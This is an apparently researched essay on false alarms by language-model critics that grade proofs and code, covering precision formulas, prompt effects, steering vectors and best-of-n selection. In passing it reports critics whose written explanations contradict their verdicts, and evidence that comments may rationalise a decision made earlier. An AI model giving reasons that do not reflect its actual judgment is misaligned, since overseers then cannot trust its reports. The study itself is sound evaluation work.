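Alarm precision depends on the critic's two rates and on how often the solver makes mistakes, so an evaluator can calculate it for any mix of solutions. Let e be the share of solutions that are flawed, d the critic's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Out of N solutions, eN are flawed, and the critic rejects edN of them. The other (1 − e)N are error-free, and it rejects (1 − e)fN of those. This gives

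alarm precision = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f).

For GPT-5.5 on VerifierBench, d is 0.733 and f is 0.211. If half of the solutions are flawed, precision is 0.3665 / (0.3665 + 0.1055), or about 78 percent. If a tenth are flawed, precision falls to 0.0733 / (0.0733 + 0.1899), or about 28 percent. The table applies the formula to four of the critics that Kong and colleagues tested. The first three columns of figures are taken or directly derived from their results.

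| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision, half flawed | Precision, a tenth flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 21.1% | 73.3% | 78% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 37.9% | 91% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 6.0% | 49.0% | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 66% | 18% |

Suppose that a solver produces 1,000 proofs and 100 are flawed. GPT-5.5 would raise 73 correct alarms and 190 false ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 would raise 38 correct alarms and 32 false ones. The better choice depends on whether the reviewer has time to read 263 alarms instead of 70 to find 35 more errors. GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-5.5 because it raises more false alarms and misses more errors. GPT-5.2's harmonic mean is slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's (65.9 against 64.4), even though its false-alarm rate is more than five times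 as high.

As a rule of thumb, most alarms are false when e is below f / (d + f), the value at which correct and false alarms are equally common. This threshold is about 22 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Switching to a better solver may push e below the threshold even if the critic stays the same.

The formula holds d and f fixed when the solver changes, which is probably too optimistic. Pandit and colleagues found that all three critics they compared caught errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger solvers. If a better solver's remaining mistakes are harder to find, d falls along with e, and precision drops further than the table shows.

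The detection rates in the table also count a rejection as correct whatever reason the critic gives. Kong and colleagues computed a second score that gives full credit on a flawed proof only if the objections match the experts' notes, with partial credit for weaker matches. On this score, GPT-5.5 fell from 73.3 to 55.1. Its individual objections must therefore have lower precision than its verdicts.

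Gull and colleagues directly measured how often a model judge's objections were correct. Three domain experts for each branch of engineering labeled every step of 300 solutions by five models. The judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, then read the solutions alongside the reference steps and flagged conceptual errors and miscalculations. Overall, 64 percent of its flags marked a real error, compared with 7 of the 15 flags in solutions that reached the right answer.

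The lower figure is expected from the formula because errors are rarer in such solutions, but with only 15 flags the true precision could be anywhere from about 25 to 70 percent. The judge's task was also hard because a program had already recomputed the displayed arithmetic and removed the steps it could show to be wrong. Experts confirmed 171 of 189 flags from that program on solutions by other models. The best reward model that Gull and colleagues tested did worse than the judge, since three out of four of its flags in right-answer solutions were false.

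### How step alarms add up in long solutions

The gap between the false-alarm rate per step and the rate per solution grows with the length of the solution. If a critic wrongly flags 2 percent of correct steps, independently from step to step, it rejects an error-free solution of 10 steps with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. For 30 steps, the probability is about 45 percent.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected fewer error-free solutions than this calculation predicts, and the gap is wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini flagged 11.9 percent of the correct steps, so with independent alarms it would have rejected about 68 percent of error-free solutions of nine steps, but it rejected 19 percent. A critic that misreads a definition can object to every later step that uses it, which would concentrate its alarms in fewer solutions.

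The independence formula therefore shows how false alarms could add up over a long solution, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a critic will reject one. GPT-5's 14 percent rejection rate on Hard2Verify matches that of a critic that independently flags 1.7 percent of steps in error-free nine-step solutions. At the same rate per step, such a critic would reject 40 percent of error-free 30-step solutions. The Hard2Verify results don't show whether GPT-5 would reject that many, because grouped alarms could lower the figure and harder late steps could raise it. An evaluator who plans to use a critic on long proofs has to test it on proofs of similar length.

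Another weakness of per-step rates is that the division into steps is arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues noticed that some solvers broke their solutions into many tiny paragraphs and others into a few dense ones. They had a language model redraw the boundaries so that each step made a complete point. Without such a procedure, a critic's per-step false-alarm rate can fall because a solver writes shorter steps, even if the critic rejects the same solutions.

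### The case that critics accept too much

Several of the studies that document false alarms conclude that the opposite error, accepting flawed reasoning, is worse. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models, and all of them accepted flawed proofs at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7 percent of flawed proofs and rejected 21.1 percent of valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1 percent of flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues call the rejection of invalid proofs the main bottleneck.

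Pandit and colleagues found the same tendency in a more extreme form. From stronger critics to weaker ones, the detection rate fell towards zero and the acceptance rate rose towards 100 percent. GPT-4.1 accepted 98 percent of the correct steps and caught 14 percent of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also read the output of another critic, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it accepted under-justified claims. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere. The human annotators caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct without mentioning the generalization.

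Results from outside competition mathematics are similar. Gonzalez and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5's scores in QEDBench were up to 0.18 points higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 points higher. In Gull and colleagues' experiment with matched pairs, the four judges labeled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that score steps without commenting on them. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95 percent of correct steps and caught only 31 percent of wrong ones. The researchers attribute this partly to training data in which most steps are correct, even though most complete solutions contain an error. The one exception in their comparison, GenPRM-7B, rejected nearly half of the correct steps and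 caught 74 percent of the wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to worry more about missed errors. Suppose that a solver is right with probability p, and that a critic accepts a flawed solution with probability α. The user generates a very large number of solutions and picks one that the critic accepts. If the critic never raises a false alarm, the chosen solution is correct with probability

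p / (p + (1 − p)·α).

The share of accepted solutions that are correct is below 1 whenever α, the critic's rate of missed errors, is above zero, however many solutions the user generates. If the critic raises false alarms but never misses an error, every accepted solution is correct, but it takes longer to get one because the user has to generate more solutions.

The contrast is this sharp only because each half of the theorem assumes the critic never makes the other kind of mistake. For a critic that makes both, the probability becomes p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)α), and false alarms also lower the ceiling. With GPT-5.5's rates on VerifierBench and a solver that is right half the time, the ceiling is 79 percent without false alarms and 75 percent with them. Missed errors still lower the ceiling more than false alarms do in this example, so the correction weakens Agrawal and colleagues'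 conclusion but does not overturn it.

Whether missed errors also outnumber false alarms depends on how often the solver is wrong. If a fraction e of solutions are flawed, and a critic detects a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the correct ones, it misses errors in e(1 − d) of all solutions and raises false alarms on (1 − e)f. False alarms outnumber missed errors for Claude Opus 4.8 only if fewer than about 5 percent of solutions are flawed, and for GPT-5.5 if fewer than about 44 percent are. The claim that critics accept too much therefore holds for most of the critics in these studies, and for nearly all of them when half of the solutions are flawed, but it is unreliable for a strict critic checking a good solver.

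Counts also don't show how much harm each mistake does. A missed error can end up in a published proof, whereas a person can often dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Someone with time to check the alarms might well accept five false ones for each additional error found, while someone without that time might not accept even one.

### When the label is wrong

All of these rates assume that the experts were right. If they overlooked an error, a critic that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, particularly on olympiad problems, and their agreement figures give some idea of where. The first three experts agreed on 96 percent of the error-free GSM8K solutions and 80 percent of those from Omni-MATH. In the other 20 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions, at least one expert had marked an error that the majority did not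 accept. Some of these experts may have been right, so a critic that agrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

If a share m of the solutions labeled error-free contain an error, and the critic catches those errors at its usual detection rate d, the measured false-alarm rate is (1 − m)f + m·d, where f is the true rate. If m were 5 percent on VerifierBench, GPT-5.5's true rate would be about 18 percent instead of 21. Claude Opus 4.8's would be about 1.8 percent instead of 3.6, so half of its apparent false alarms would be real detections. Errors that experts overlook are probably harder than average for critics too, which would make both corrections smaller. Still, wrong labels distort low false-alarm rates the most, so label quality will increasingly limit what a test can measure as critics improve.

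More annotation helps, but experts aren't always consistent. In Gull and colleagues' study, each expert labeled seven solutions a second time without seeing their first labels, and their labels changed on some items. The experts also agreed less about individual steps than about final answers. The researchers had them judge the disputed steps again blind, 255 in all.

Labels can also be biased towards the critics' own opinions. Kong and colleagues showed their experts model-written assessments of each proof, but told them not to trust these by default. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use language models. In either benchmark, a persuasive but false objection could have influenced a label, and a critic that repeated the objection would then get credit for detecting an error.

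Having experts recheck only the solutions labeled error-free that the critic rejected saves money and will find some true alarms. But it biases the result, because it can remove false alarms from the count and never add any. The experts should also recheck a sample of the solutions that the critic accepted, and of those labeled flawed, without knowing the critic's verdict on any of them.

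## Why critics object to correct steps

A developer whose critic raises too many false alarms can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Rewording the prompt takes minutes, editing the critic's internal states requires an open model, and replacing the critic changes many things at once. Researchers have run controlled experiments on prompts and internal states, but the evidence on model size and family is correlational.

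### Strict grading prompts

Naik and colleagues gave six models the same olympiad-level proofs under three prompts. One prompt contained few instructions, one used a marking scheme, and one, called GIMO, required a strict check of every step. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. GIMO reduced balanced accuracy the most, by 27.3 percent for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, and made the models more likely to reject correct proofs.

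If the 27.3 percent is in percentage points, the two shares fell by 54.6 points in total. Most models missed almost no errors with GIMO, so GPT-5.2's detection rate probably didn't fall. In that case, its false-alarm rate must have risen by more than 50 points.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had already compared GIMO with two other prompts, OPC and General Summary. OPC instructs the critic to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. General Summary asks for a review of each step in order but sets no special standard of rigor. The table shows false-alarm rates on 429 competition proofs, with each verdict decided by a majority of five runs.

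| Critic | OPC | General Summary | GIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 21.5% | 32.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.9% | 13.5% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.1% | 18.0% | 39.2% |

GIMO also prevented many missed errors. The published figures for gpt-oss-120B imply that about 22 percent of the proofs were correct. In 1,000 such proofs, switching from OPC to GIMO would raise false alarms from about 47 to 162 and cut missed errors from about 62 to 3.

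Some of these alarms may have been partly justified, because Mahdavi and colleagues counted proofs that scored 6 out of 7 as correct. But Naik and colleagues, who mostly required the full 7 points, saw the same shift towards rejection.

These experiments test the effect of the prompt, because they changed it while keeping the proofs and models the same. They don't show which part of the GIMO prompt is responsible. The prompt makes finding issues the critic's only task, requires rigorous justification of every step, and forbids the critic to fill gaps. The ban on filling gaps could easily lead to over-strict objections, because it stops the critic from testing whether a gap is easy to fill.

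A shorter instruction can have a similar effect on a weak critic. Zhou and colleagues compared ProcessBench's basic prompt with one that tells the critic to recalculate and be "as critical as possible". With the second prompt, the share of error-free grade-school solutions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B accepted fell from 96.4 to 76.7 percent, while its detection rate rose only from 17.9 to 22.2 percent. For 100 error-free and 100 flawed solutions, that would mean about 20 more false alarms and 4 more detections.

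The instructions had a different effect on the larger Qwen3-8B. Its false-alarm rate rose from 3.6 to 5.7 percent on the grade-school problems but fell by about 2 points on each of the three harder parts of ProcessBench. The model also found more errors on all four parts. The instruction to recalculate may have helped the larger model more, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two instructions.

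Prompts can also become too strict when their designers reward only the detection of errors. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, refine a set of prompts until gpt-oss-120B could identify the actual error in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs. The resulting 12 prompts together caught 137 of the errors. But on a larger set of 1,000 proofs, individual prompts rejected up to 37.3 percent of the correct ones. (Naik and colleagues then searched for a set of prompts that vote on each proof, to reduce these false alarms.)

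One of the 12 prompts, Extreme Skeptic, tells the critic to assume that a proof is incorrect and to reject it if any step is in any doubt. Even with this prompt, the critic found the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs.

### Checking steps one at a time

Naik and colleagues suggest a potential cause of GIMO's false alarms, though they didn't test it. A critic that checks one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent gap. This explanation is plausible for a proof that states a claim in one paragraph and justifies it two paragraphs later. It would also fit ProofGrader's tendency to penalize a false start that the solver later abandons.

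Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B divide each proof into steps, then prompted it separately for each step, with that step highlighted, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. The false-alarm rate was 63.6 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the ordinary whole-proof method.

Mahdavi and colleagues blame this result, which seems to support the conjecture, on the rule that every step must pass. Under this rule, even a critic that understood the structure of each proof perfectly could reject most correct proofs, because it might occasionally flag a correct step, and one flagged step is enough to reject a proof. The experiment therefore shows that this way of judging steps causes false alarms. It doesn't show that the critic lost sight of the whole argument.

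The General Summary prompt also asks for a step-by-step review, yet all three critics in the table raised far fewer false alarms with it than with GIMO. This is evidence against a simple version of the conjecture. GIMO's standard of rigor, or its ban on filling gaps, probably matters more than the order in which the critic reads. A developer could test this by removing the ban and keeping the step-by-step format.

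### Asking for explanations and corrections

Code review offers a cleaner test of how the output a critic is asked to write affects its false alarms. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested three models on correct Python programs, each paired with a description of what it should do. One prompt asked only whether the program met the description. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. On HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6 percent of the correct programs with the first prompt, 78.0 percent with the second and 89.0 percent with the third.

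That experiment included no faulty programs, so it couldn't show whether models also caught more errors with the longer prompts. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired each correct program with a buggy version and tested five models on more than 700 tasks. The table gives false-alarm rates on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger collection of basic tasks.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
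|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

For GPT-4o, the full prompt's extra false alarms outweighed any gain in detection. On MBPP, it raised the number of false alarms from 184 to 451, while the verdict-only prompt had missed only 19 errors. Even if the full prompt had caught all 19, it would have added about 14 false alarms for each additional detection.

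Asking for an explanation alone has a less clear effect. Across three benchmarks, the third smaller than the others, it increased the false-alarm rate in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. Mistral Small raised fewer false alarms with explanations on all three benchmarks.

The full prompt raised the rate in all fifteen combinations, but some of the increases are within the variation between runs. When Jin and Chen ran the full prompt again for a later experiment, Gemini's rates on HumanEval and MBPP were 25.0 and 30.1 percent, slightly below its verdict-only rates in the table. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama were far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation, and GPT-4o's rates barely changed in the second run.

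Both longer prompts require the critic to give its verdict before its explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation can't change the verdict. For models that answer directly, the request itself must therefore have made rejection more likely, possibly because asking for a correction suggests that there is something to correct.

This may explain why these results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's drop in false alarms on the Game of 24, where it reasoned before giving a verdict. In the 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that makes the critic summarize what the program should do, summarize what it does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6 to 14.6 percent. Another prompt, which makes the critic list the requirements and check each one, lowered the rate to 28.0 percent on HumanEval but raised it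 from 36.3 to 51.7 percent on MBPP. The test included no faulty programs, so even the first prompt might only have made GPT-4o more lenient.

### Requirements that the task never stated

The critics' explanations suggest why they reject correct steps, but don't prove it. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2 percent, the critic claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example that the program would fail on. In 14.1 percent, it imposed a requirement that wasn't in the task; in 13.2 percent, it alleged a boundary mistake, such as confusing "less than" with "at most"; and in 11.7 percent, it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these false alarms were therefore closer to hallucinated errors than to the pedantry that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's reviews of proofs.

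Models also add unstated requirements when they write programs to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Kong and colleagues' proof benchmark of the same name, studies programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. Its researchers examined 16 faulty checkers that had rejected valid solutions 119 times. Some rejected a permitted way of representing the answer, and others rejected calls to tools that the user had authorized.

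The researchers picked these checkers because they had failed, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. Eight of the 16 had never fully passed a valid solution in their own self-tests. The other eight had passed some, but only because the self-tests contained no solutions of the kind that the checker wrongly forbade. These failures suggest that a developer should run a simple test of a critic, using valid solutions that differ in form, including some that the critic's author didn't expect.

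A critic can also penalize a correct response because it treats a false problem statement as true. Gonzalez and colleagues found this in problems that ask for a proof of something untrue, where the right response is a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 marked one such response down significantly, apparently because the solver hadn't done what the problem asked. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave another 0.9 out of 1, although it wrote that the solver's insight was better than the problem statement. That score still counts as a pass in QEDBench, so the second mistake is mild.

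The same deference can make a critic miss errors. On an algebra problem with a false claim, human experts gave the "proofs" zero, while nearly every leading model gave them 0.9. These are individual cases, and Gonzalez and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by comparing scores before and after correcting the problem statement.

### The tendency to reject before the comment begins

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the critic itself and noticed that Qwen3-8B's comments often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one ProcessBench solution, a step calculates the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle. The critic objected that the diagram didn't make clear which dimension belonged to which side and concluded that the step was wrong, even though the area is 20 square yards either way.

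Zhou and colleagues suspected that a critic's tendency to accept or reject a step is already present at the paragraph break before its comment on that step. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and a paragraph break is one of them. Each layer of the model represents a token, along with information from the text before it, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If they are right, changing the hidden state at the break should change the critic's verdict.

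They tested this by constructing a "leniency vector":

1. They took 500 solutions labeled error-free and had the critic write 16 critiques of each.
2. They kept the solutions that the critic accepted in some critiques and rejected in others.
3. In each critique, they found the comment on the relevant step and recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before it.
4. They averaged the states that came before correct acceptances, averaged those that came before false rejections, and subtracted the second average from the first.

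The leniency vector is d = h̄(true acceptance) − h̄(false rejection). Since the critic had accepted and rejected the same solutions, the difference should mostly reflect its tendency to accept or reject a step rather than the solution's content. However, the labels came from an automatic process, so some "false" rejections may have been right.

While the critic wrote a new critique, the researchers added a multiple α of this vector to the hidden state h at every paragraph break. They then rescaled the result to its original length:

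h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best setting removed 56.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's false alarms, which would lower its false-alarm rate from 17.0 percent to about 7.4 percent. In the rectangle example, the critic now read the two dimensions off the diagram, confirmed the area and accepted the step. It also accepted the step that squares 2.8284 to get 8.

A strictness vector, made the same way from flawed solutions, removed up to 33.3 percent of the cases in which the critic accepted a flawed solution. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths on the same problems and reported the best result. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36.

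Because the experiment intervened on the state at the break, it shows that this state influences the verdict. In a separate correlational test, a simple classifier learned to predict from these states whether the critic was about to detect an error or miss it. Zhou and colleagues used this test to choose the layers for later experiments. The test covered only flawed solutions, so the evidence about false alarms comes mainly from the leniency vector.

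None of this proves that the critic decides without checking. It has already processed the whole solution by the time it reaches the break, so its hidden state may partly reflect a check that it never writes down. If so, its written comment may be a poor guide to why it rejected a step. Jin and Chen found a hint of this in code review. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93 percent of those it rejected the code but gave an explanation that read like approval.

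### Adjusting strictness for each solution

Using the strictness vector on every solution makes the critic catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The leniency vector does the reverse, so a developer who only wants fewer false alarms could use it on every solution and accept more missed errors. Neither vector makes the critic better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with a method called VerifySteer. A small neural network uses the critic's hidden states for the problem and solution to estimate how likely the solution is to be correct. The method adds the strictness vector if the estimate is low, the leniency vector if it is high, and nothing if it is in between. It also skips any paragraph break where the hidden state already points in the desired direction.

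The table shows simple averages over the four parts of ProcessBench. VerifySteer was used with the prompt that asks for maximum criticism.

| Critic | Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Basic prompt | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt | 39.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt with VerifySteer | 31.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic prompt | 17.8% | 55.2% |
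| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt | 16.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt with VerifySteer | 16.4% | 63.7% |

Compared with the critical prompt alone, VerifySteer lowered the average false-alarm rate and raised the average detection rate for both models, with little extra computation. It can improve both rates because the small network adds information about which solutions are likely to contain errors. But for Qwen3-8B, the gain was almost entirely in detection. For Qwen3-1.7B, the method reversed only a third of the increase in false alarms caused by the critical prompt, leaving twice as many as with the basic prompt.

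The results on Hard2Verify were also mixed. For FARE-20B, a critic already trained to find errors, the detection rate rose from 28.5 to 37.3 percent and the false-alarm rate fell from 23.8 to 19.0 percent, a difference of only two solutions. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the detection rate rose from 18.0 to 21.5 percent, but the false-alarm rate also rose slightly, from 21.4 to 23.8 percent.

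### Model size and family

If changing the prompt doesn't help, a developer may try a larger critic. Lu and colleagues compared 21 models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Within each family, larger models consistently raised fewer false alarms. They did not consistently miss fewer errors, and often missed more.

False-alarm rates may stop falling much among stronger models. Naik and colleagues found that the average rates of their smaller open models, the smallest of which had about 20 billion parameters, and of the leading models differed by only 1.1 percentage points. The leading models were better mainly because they missed fewer errors.

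A small model can have a low false-alarm rate because it accepts almost everything. With the basic prompt on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen3-1.7B had a false-alarm rate of 17.4 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-1.7B detected only 8.0 percent of the errors, while Qwen3-8B detected more than half.

A critic might also raise more false alarms on correct solutions written in an unfamiliar way, if models favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest this preference to explain their finding that models good at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family.

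Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, since on Hard2Verify it raised more false alarms on GPT-5's steps than on its own. But the two models' solutions may have differed in difficulty or level of detail. Models of different sizes and families also differ in training, which can itself make a critic stricter. A fairer test would have the critic judge two versions of the same correct solution, one in its own style and one in another model's.

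## What false alarms do to best-of-n selection and training rewards

Developers often have a program act on a critic's verdicts without anyone reading the objections, for example to choose one of several solutions or to reward a model during training. A false alarm then causes the program to discard or penalize correct work.

### Keeping a solution that the critic accepts

The simplest form of best-of-n selection keeps any solution that the critic accepts. The program can stop at the first accepted solution or choose at random among several. Let p be the share of the solver's solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts (one minus the false-alarm rate), and m the share of flawed solutions that it accepts (one minus the detection rate).

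Out of all the solver's solutions, a share p·a are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·m are flawed and accepted. As in the correction to Agrawal and colleagues' theorem, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·m).

In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 percent of the valid proofs and 26.7 percent of the flawed ones. If a solver got 200 of 1,000 proofs right, GPT-5.5 would at those rates accept 158 correct proofs and 214 flawed ones, so 42 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct. Without false alarms, it would accept all 200 correct proofs, and the share would be 48 percent.

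Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p·a gives

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·(m/a)),

so for a given solver the quality of the accepted solutions depends only on the ratio m/a. If the critic became harsher in a way that halved both a and m, the share would stay at 42 percent. The program would just need more candidates, an average of 5.4 per acceptance instead of 2.7.

The table applies the formula to four of the critics that Kong and colleagues tested, again with a solver that is right 20 percent of the time.

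| Critic | False-alarm rate | m/a | Accepted solutions that are correct | Candidates needed per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1% | 0.34 | 42% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 0.52 | 32% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 0.54 | 32% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 0.64 | 28% | 1.5 |

A developer who picked the critic with the lowest false-alarm rate to filter proofs would choose Claude Opus 4.8, which is the worst filter of the four because it accepts 62 percent of flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 filters about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro despite raising many more false alarms.

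Even a critic that rejects most correct solutions can be a good filter. With the strict GIMO prompt, gpt-oss-120B rejected nearly three quarters of correct proofs in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests. But the published rates imply that about 95 percent of the proofs it accepted were correct, compared with about 74 percent with the more lenient OPC prompt. The price is that it would accept one proof in 16 instead of one in 4. (The 95 percent is uncertain, since it rests on only one or two flawed proofs that slipped through.)

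Reducing false alarms does not always improve selection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to competition problems. Using the majority of nine calls instead of a single call reduced false alarms, raising the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. But it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The ratio of wrong-answer to correct-answer acceptance rates (m/a) rose slightly, and selection did not improve.

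### Testing the formula

Lu and colleagues define a critic's "gain" as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. With the symbols above, the gain is

p(1 − p)(a − m) / (p·a + (1 − p)·m),

which is positive whenever the critic accepts correct solutions more readily than flawed ones. For GPT-5.5 in the worked example it is 22 percentage points.

To test whether the gain predicts real improvements, they paired each of 12 models as solver with each of the same 12 as critic, for 144 pairs. The solver kept trying until the critic accepted a solution, and after ten rejections the program kept the last attempt. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of candidates.

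Their results also show that a lower false-alarm rate does not guarantee a larger gain from checking. After training to reason, models from two Qwen families raised fewer false alarms on their own solutions, but they also accepted more of their own flawed solutions, and the gain from checking their own work fell. The gain from checking solutions by other model families rose.

The predicted gain can be too high when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a solver always gets one problem right and another wrong, and the critic accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of flawed ones. Over both problems, 80 percent of accepted solutions are correct and the solver's accuracy is 50 percent, so the predicted gain is 30 points. The real gain is zero, because no amount of sampling produces a correct solution to the second problem. The correlation Lu and colleagues found means the formula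 is useful for comparing pairs of models, but the predicted gain isn't a reliable estimate of the actual improvement.

### When there are only a few candidates

With few candidates, the critic may reject them all. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case. Let s = p·a + (1 − p)·m be the probability that the critic accepts a random candidate. If the program draws n candidates and returns nothing when the critic rejects all of them, it returns a correct solution with probability

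(p·a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share from the previous formula, and the second is the probability that the critic accepts at least one candidate. In the worked example with GPT-5.5, the result is 16 percent for one candidate, 36 percent for four and 42 percent for sixteen. Without false alarms it would be 20, 43 and 48 percent.

With a single candidate, the critic can only lower the number of correct solutions. Iyengar found a clear case in published data on a software agent that repairs bugs in real code repositories. The agent's first attempt fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs. When the agent submitted only the attempts that a language model rated at least 50 percent likely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, which implies that the critic rejected about 23 percent of the correct repairs.

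In the same data, the best policy was to use no critic with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. This makes sense because a strict critic is useful only when there are other attempts to choose from.

A program can also return a rejected candidate if it has nothing better, as Lu and colleagues did. With one candidate, this removes the loss, because the verdict no longer affects which answer the program returns. But a rejected candidate is usually wrong. In the worked example, a solution that GPT-5.5 rejects has only about a 7 percent chance of being correct. Whether to return it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

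### Can more samples make up for false alarms?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false alarms matter less than missed errors, since one can generate more samples until the critic accepts a correct solution. They were discussing proof checkers, programs that never accept an invalid proof. With these, a false alarm only requires generating another sample.

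The argument is weaker for language-model critics because they also accept flawed solutions. In the worked example, if GPT-5.5 wrongly rejects a correct proof and the program keeps sampling, the next proof GPT-5.5 accepts will be flawed 58 percent of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues' experiments offer little evidence about false alarms, because the unit tests they used as a critic never rejected a correct program. These were the original HumanEval tests, and a larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The experiments suggest, however, that generating more attempts is sometimes bad advice. When the researchers assumed that accepting a faulty program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they plotted. A solver finishes the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder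 tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be faulty. A developer who has to stop after five attempts can't make up for many false alarms by generating more programs.

### Correct solutions that the critic never accepts

More samples do not help if the critic rejects every correct solution to a problem. For that problem a is zero, and so is the chance of selecting a correct solution, however large n is. An average false-alarm rate does not show how often this happens.

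For example, suppose that a critic never misses an error and accepts 78.9 percent of correct solutions, and that the solver is right 20 percent of the time on every problem. If the false alarms fall at random, the program returns a correct solution to 94 percent of problems with 16 candidates and to practically all of them with 100. If the critic instead accepts every correct solution to 78.9 percent of the problems and none to the rest, its average is the same, but the program succeeds on only 77 percent of problems with 16 candidates and can never exceed 78.9 percent.

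Stroebl and colleagues write that a critic could reject every correct solution, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. *VerifierBench* shows that it does happen with checking programs written by language models. In the records the paper analyzes, most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every case of their task, valid or not. In all 36 configurations tested, the programs were also less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

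Unlike a program, a language-model critic may accept a solution on one run and reject it on the next. But its false alarms can be concentrated on harder problems, as Qwen3-8B's were in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The solver produces fewer correct solutions to these problems, so wrongly rejecting one matters more.

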